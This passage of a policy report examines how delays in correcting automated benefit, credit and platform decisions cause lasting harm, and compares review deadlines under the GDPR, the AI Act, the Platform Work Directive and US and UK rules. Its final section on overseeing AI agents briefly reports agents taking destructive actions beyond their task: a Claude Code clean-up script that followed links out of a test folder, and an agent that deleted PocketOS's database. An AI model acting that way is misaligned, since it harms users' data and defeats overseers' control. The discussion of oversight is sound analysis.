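| Criminal charges per person | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| Charges for crimes that bring in money, such as theft | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Chance of spending time in prison in a given year | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Chance of earning over $15,000 in a given year | 11% | 16% |

The rise in total charges is statistically weaker than the other three results. The two groups also differed slightly in some of the rarer diagnoses. But Deshpande and Mueller-Smith found no similar jump at the same date in 1994, 1995 or 1997, so the law is the most plausible cause.

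The effect of removal from SSI at 18 on criminal charges lasted after most of its effect on SSI receipt had faded. Removal lowered the chance of receiving SSI by 45 percentage points from 1997 to 2001, but by only 14 points from 2007 to 2012. Between those two periods, its effect on the chance of being charged with a money-making crime rose from 3.6 points to 5.7.

The gap in SSI narrowed mostly because people in the comparison group also left the programme, so the study doesn't test what happens when an agency reverses a removal. It does suggest that losing the benefit at 18 does more damage than losing it later. About a third of the increase in money-related charges during and after the recession came from people with no earlier charge who had held legal jobs, so some of the harm took a decade to appear.

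These removals followed the law, and some of the young people could work. Someone wrongly removed despite being unable to work would have fewer legal ways to replace the lost income. The effect could be worse for them, but the study can't show whether it is.

### A drug subsidy that ended by the calendar

Death is the most obvious harm that a correction can't undo. Older and disabled Americans on Medicare who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, automatically get a subsidy for their medicines. If they lose Medicaid, the month they lose it determines how long they keep the subsidy. Someone who loses Medicaid in June keeps the subsidy until December, while someone who loses Medicaid in July keeps the subsidy until December of the following year.

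*Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025) compared 969,606 people who lost Medicaid in the first half of a year with 920,158 who lost it in the second half. Seventeen months later, 78.3 per 1,000 of the first group had died, compared with 75.3 of the second. The difference of 3.0 per 1,000 comes to about 2,900 additional deaths in the first group. Among the fifth of people with the highest drug spending, the difference was 5.6 per 1,000.

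Many people in the first group seem to have regained the subsidy quickly. If equal numbers had lost Medicaid each month and nobody had regained the subsidy, the first group would have kept it for 8.5 months on average and the second for 14.5, a gap of six months. The actual averages were 13.6 and 15.3 months, a gap of 1.7. The higher death rate appeared even though regaining the subsidy had closed most of the gap.

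This study probably includes more wrongful decisions than the others. According to MedPath's *Medicare Low-Income Drug Subsidy Loss Linked to Higher Mortality Rates*, more than half of those who lost Medicaid regained it within a year, which suggests administrative errors were common. A separate survey, *Medicaid Unwinding Experiences in Dual-Eligible Older Adults*, found that 11.4% of respondents had lost Medicaid in the previous six months and that about half of them had regained it. But regaining coverage doesn't prove the loss was a mistake, because a person's income can rise and then fall again.

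The comparison is valid only if the month in which people lose Medicaid affects deaths solely through the subsidy. This isn't certain, because deaths also vary with the season and people who lose coverage in spring may differ from those who lose it in autumn. Roberts, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) examined these assumptions in an appendix to *Loss of subsidized drug coverage and mortality following Medicaid disenrollment*. Their estimate of 18 deaths per 1,000 for a full year without the subsidy is less certain, because they multiplied the measured effect by six, which assumes that harm grows evenly with time.

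### Why some effects last longer than others

Savings probably explain part of the difference. A person with $5,000 in the bank can buy medicines until the subsidy returns, while someone with nothing may stop taking them at once. The Swedish pawn borrowers were also poor, with incomes of around $12,000 a year. But Autor and colleagues found that delay did more long-term damage to the employment of applicants who had earned more before they applied, probably because they had better jobs to return to.

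Access to other credit matters too. Many of the Americans in the bankruptcy study already had credit despite their flags. Just before the flag disappeared, 41% had a mortgage and the average card limit was almost $2,800. People whom every lender refuses would presumably gain more from losing a flag, but these figures suggest that the sample included few such people.

Age may explain why the damage faded in one study and grew in another. Disability applicants were 47 on average, and the effect on their employment shrank by more than half between the third year and the sixth. The other study followed people from age 18, when they may not have finished school or held a steady job. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith suggest that a first conviction can make legal work harder to find, which makes further crime more likely.

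How often people check a record when making later decisions matters only if they give it weight. In Sweden, employers who checked the registry employed about 37% of the workforce, and landlords, insurers and phone companies also checked it. American employers often check credit reports too, yet an old bankruptcy hardly affected people's jobs.

### Records that a correction doesn't reach

One wrong record can lead to others. Suppose a benefit agency's software confuses a woman with someone of the same name and records that she has started a job, so the agency stops her benefit. The city housing office copies the false wages into its own system and raises her rent. Short of money, she misses a credit card payment, and the card company reports it. Four months later, a reviewer corrects the agency's file and she receives her back pay.

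That corrects only one of the three records. The housing office keeps charging the higher rent until its next yearly check, because it copied the wages and doesn't look at the agency's file again. The late payment can stay on her credit report for seven years. A dispute with the credit bureau would probably fail, because she did pay late. A landlord who reads the report won't know that an agency's mistake caused the late payment.

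These records can multiply during a delay. If each record led to one new record every month, correcting the first after one month would leave one more to find, while correcting it after four months would leave fifteen. Real records don't multiply so evenly, but people often can't trace even a few of them.

The drug subsidy works better because people who regain Medicaid automatically qualify for the subsidy again. About 85% of recipients qualify through Medicaid, so losing Medicaid often ends the subsidy too. Correcting a record can also correct later decisions that depend on its current version, but decisions based on an old copy have to be corrected separately.

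True records are harder to deal with, because they contain no error to correct. A year out of work remains on a person's CV even if a wrongful refusal caused it. If a young man is convicted of theft after losing his benefit at 18, restoring the benefit at 20 won't erase the conviction.

### Following people whose refusals were overturned

None of these studies follows people whose automated refusals were overturned at different speeds. Such a study would directly test how much harm a faster review prevents. An agency with a backlog could choose at random which appeals to hear first, without lengthening the average wait. Researchers could then compare people whose refusals it overturned after two weeks with those who waited four months.

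If three extra months of waiting reduced employment by as much as Autor and colleagues' monthly estimate implies, the share of people with a job would fall from 9.7% to about 8.5%. By a standard calculation, the study would need roughly 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The number of people available shouldn't be an obstacle, since the three US credit bureaus reported relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025.

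The agency would also have to record why it overturned each refusal. Otherwise the results would mix people whom the software wrongly refused with people who became eligible while they waited. Researchers would need to follow both groups for years, because the harm to some of the 18-year-olds appeared only in the next recession.

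## Review periods in laws on automated decisions

A delay of a few months in correcting a wrong decision can affect someone's work for years, so the deadline a law sets for correction matters. The main EU rules are Article 22 of the GDPR (the general data protection law), Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act, and the Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024), which protects people who find work through apps. Only the Platform Work Directive sets a deadline for correcting a decision. None of these laws automatically suspends a decision during review.

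| Rule | Trigger | Who must act, and when | Suspension | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | The organisation, normally within a month of a request | No | A person reconsiders the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system is in use | The system's maker, at the design stage | Only if the overseer steps in | The overseer can override or stop the system |
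| AI Act, Article 86 | A high-risk system's output leads to a harmful decision | The organisation using the system, with no deadline | No | An explanation |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Software makes or supports a decision about a worker | The platform, within two weeks | No | Correction, or compensation if correction is impossible |

### The GDPR and the right to contest

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bans decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on either of these must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

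Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the organisation has one month to tell the person what it has done about the request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or if the organisation has many requests to handle. The deadline is only for answering, so a refusal on the last day meets it.

The word "solely" in Article 22 limits who can use the article. If an employee approves the software's recommendation, the company can argue that a person made the decision. A token approval shouldn't count, but the affected person rarely knows how long the employee spent on the case. In Australia, officials reviewed each of the 985 unlawful benefit cancellations but never considered whether cancelling was appropriate.

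The European Commission wants to relax Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal moves away from the general ban. An early compromise between EU governments appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

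### The AI Act's new dates

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to spot malfunctions, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not give a rejected applicant the right to make the overseer do any of these things.

The EU AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards that companies would follow, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

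Many older systems are exempt for longer. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a bank that uses a credit-scoring system before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Companies update most AI systems often, so the exemption may not last long, but they can argue about which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

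Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 of the AI Act, the right to an explanation, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems yet. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which already exists.

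People may also not know they have anything to ask about. Their right to be told that a high-risk system is being used on them starts only on 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Other laws, including the GDPR, require notice in some cases.

### Two deadlines for platforms

The Platform Work Directive has the most precise deadlines of these laws. EU countries had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A directive binds governments, so a courier in a country that missed the date generally can't rely on it directly against a private platform.

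Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks of receiving the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct the decision within two weeks of making it.

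The review and correction periods start at different times. A worker who asks for a review on day 3 may have to wait until day 17 for a reply, although the correction was due on day 14. If illness delays the request until day 20, the correction deadline will already have passed. Read literally, the directive therefore requires platforms to check closures without waiting for complaints. This would avoid the delay while people notice a decision and file an objection. Platforms may well argue that the correction period should start when the review ends.

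The review rights in Article 11 do not apply to workers who count as business users under an older EU regulation on online platforms. A human must still make any decision to close these workers' accounts.

### The UK, California and Colorado

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, UK organisations have generally been allowed to let software make significant decisions alone, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must inform people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The new articles set no deadline for finishing a review and do not suspend the decision during it.

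California's privacy agency has written rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People can generally opt out of these automated decisions, but a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. A business can therefore replace an opt-out before the decision with an appeal afterwards, when the applicant may already have lost the flat or the job.

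Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and later postponed its start to 30 June 2026. As first passed, it let people appeal harmful decisions, with human review if technically feasible. It made an exception where an appeal wasn't in the person's best interest, for example because delay could endanger their life. The exception is a rare case of lawmakers recognising that a review can itself do irreversible harm. The state has struggled over the law since, so the 2024 wording is a useful example of how to design such a rule but not a reliable guide to what people in Colorado can claim today.

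### A courier's account closed on a Friday

Suppose a courier earns €100 a day and works every day except Monday, in an EU country that has put the directive into national law. On Friday 15 January 2027, after her last delivery, fraud-detection software closes her account because a GPS fault made her phone's location seem to jump across the city. She spends the weekend trying to reach someone. On Monday she sends a written request citing both the directive and the GDPR, and the platform receives it the same day.

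| Deadline | What is due | Pay lost by the end of that day |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 15 January | Written reasons, under the directive | None |
| Friday 29 January | Correction, under the directive | €1,200 |
| Monday 1 February | Reply to her request, under the directive | €1,400 |
| Thursday 18 February | Reply to her request, under the GDPR | €2,900 |
| Mid-April | Reply under the GDPR if the platform extends the period | €8,000 |

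If her rent is due on 1 February, two weeks without pay may make her miss it, even if the platform reopens her account on time. By mid-April, she has probably found other work or fallen behind on rent.

If an employee had approved the closure, the GDPR might not help her, but she could still ask for a review under the directive, which covers decisions that software only supports. In fact, no human decided to close the account, which gives her a second argument under the directive. But the platform could correct this by having an employee look at the same location data on Monday and close the account again. Unless that employee recognises the GPS fault, she may still be out of work even if she wins the argument about procedure.

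Article 11 requires the platform to offer adequate compensation if it can't correct the decision. If it reopens her account on 29 January, it may say that it has corrected the decision and owes her nothing more. She could then claim the €1,200 in lost pay under the directive's general right to redress, which includes compensation for damage, but this could take months. A court can order the platform to disclose evidence, such as its location records.

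Suspending the decision until it was reviewed would have kept her working, but the same rule would also keep a dishonest courier working, at the expense of customers and the platform. One compromise would be to leave the account open but withhold payment for the suspicious deliveries until someone has checked them. If the platform was wrong, it would owe her a few days' pay, and she would still have the rest of her income.

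### Stopping a system and reopening a case

Article 14 of the AI Act gives an overseer the power to stop a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR gives the affected person a right to have one decision reconsidered. Suppose an overseer at the platform notices on Saturday morning that a GPS fault is making the software close accounts, and switches it off. This protects the couriers whose accounts the software would have closed that afternoon, but the accounts it closed on Friday stay closed until someone reopens them.

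Reconsideration has the opposite weakness, because the courier may get her account back while the software goes on closing others. Australian tribunals cancelled individual Robodebt debts, but the scheme continued. The Platform Work Directive tries to address both problems. When a platform finds that a decision infringed a worker's rights, it must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if appropriate by changing the software or no longer using it. The directive also protects the people who oversee the software from dismissal for doing their job, which matters if stopping the software costs the platform money.

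Neither stopping the software nor reopening a worker's account restores shifts the worker has already lost. The overseer may also decide not to stop the software, and the reviewer may uphold the account closure.

People also need evidence to win a review. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes explaining a decision from enabling someone to challenge it. If the platform tells the courier that her fraud score was too high, she knows why it closed her account but can't show that the score was wrong. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, likewise separates the AI Act's right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision, which it bases on the GDPR.

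Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence of how the system had behaved succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for those who obtained none. Stewart warns that this doesn't show the evidence caused the success, since people with stronger cases may be more likely to obtain it. A "success" could also be a settlement of at least $50,000 or a regulator's finding, so the figures don't show how many people got back what they had lost.

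Cases in which people obtained no evidence also seem to last longer. Of these 28 cases, 17 were still running, compared with 31 of the other 140. Stewart suggests that disputes over access to evidence may cause some of the delay.

Stewart proposes letting people test a decision with changed inputs, without seeing the system's code. The courier could ask the platform to run her case again without the location jump. If the software then left her account open, she would know that the jump had determined the outcome, and a reviewer could focus on whether the jump was real. This could save days if the platform has kept the inputs and the version of the software that made the decision.

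### Whether people can oversee fast agents

An overseer at a delivery platform has hours to notice that something is wrong, while someone overseeing an AI agent may have only seconds. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 assumes people can follow what the system is doing in real time and that it is technically possible to stop or reverse its actions, and that both assumptions often fail for agents. A kill switch works only if someone has specified in advance which events should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. After an irreversible action, there may be no safe state to roll back to.

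The argument about kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones, because a person at a stop button has to recognise a failure in time but doesn't have to predict every kind of failure. The argument about rollback holds for payments and messages, but is too pessimistic about files that systems such as STRATUS and AgentRewind can restore.

These limits are a reason to hold irreversible actions before they take effect and let the agent carry out the rest. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. That inventory could also show which actions to hold. But the paper also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements. A list of dangerous actions is of little use if the agent keeps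 finding new ways to cause the same damage, as when Claude Code's clean-up script followed links out of a test folder.

The Act may also allow such holds to go unused. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that makers must design high-risk systems for oversight, but the organisations that use them, called deployers, have much weaker duties. Deployers must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise, but the Act doesn't clearly require them to implement the maker's specific oversight measures. A deployer could therefore switch off an approval step that the maker supplied.

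Many agents fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but for a typical coding agent it lists only lighter duties, mainly on transparency and sometimes on product security. An agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would therefore probably not need a stop function, even after December 2027.

Deployers have less reason to object to the cost of oversight if they hold only a few actions for review. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each call. Reviewing every call would take 100 hours a day. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated in its sample, reviewing only those 16 would take 48 minutes.

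The objection is stronger for an agent that answers customers, because Anthropic counted an email to a customer as irreversible. Holding 300 replies a day would take 15 hours. The deployer could hold only the actions that could do serious harm, such as closing an account, and let routine replies go out. But because the deployer bears the burden of every hold and the courier suffers most of the harm from a wrongful closure, a deployer that is free to choose will probably hold fewer actions than the people affected would want.
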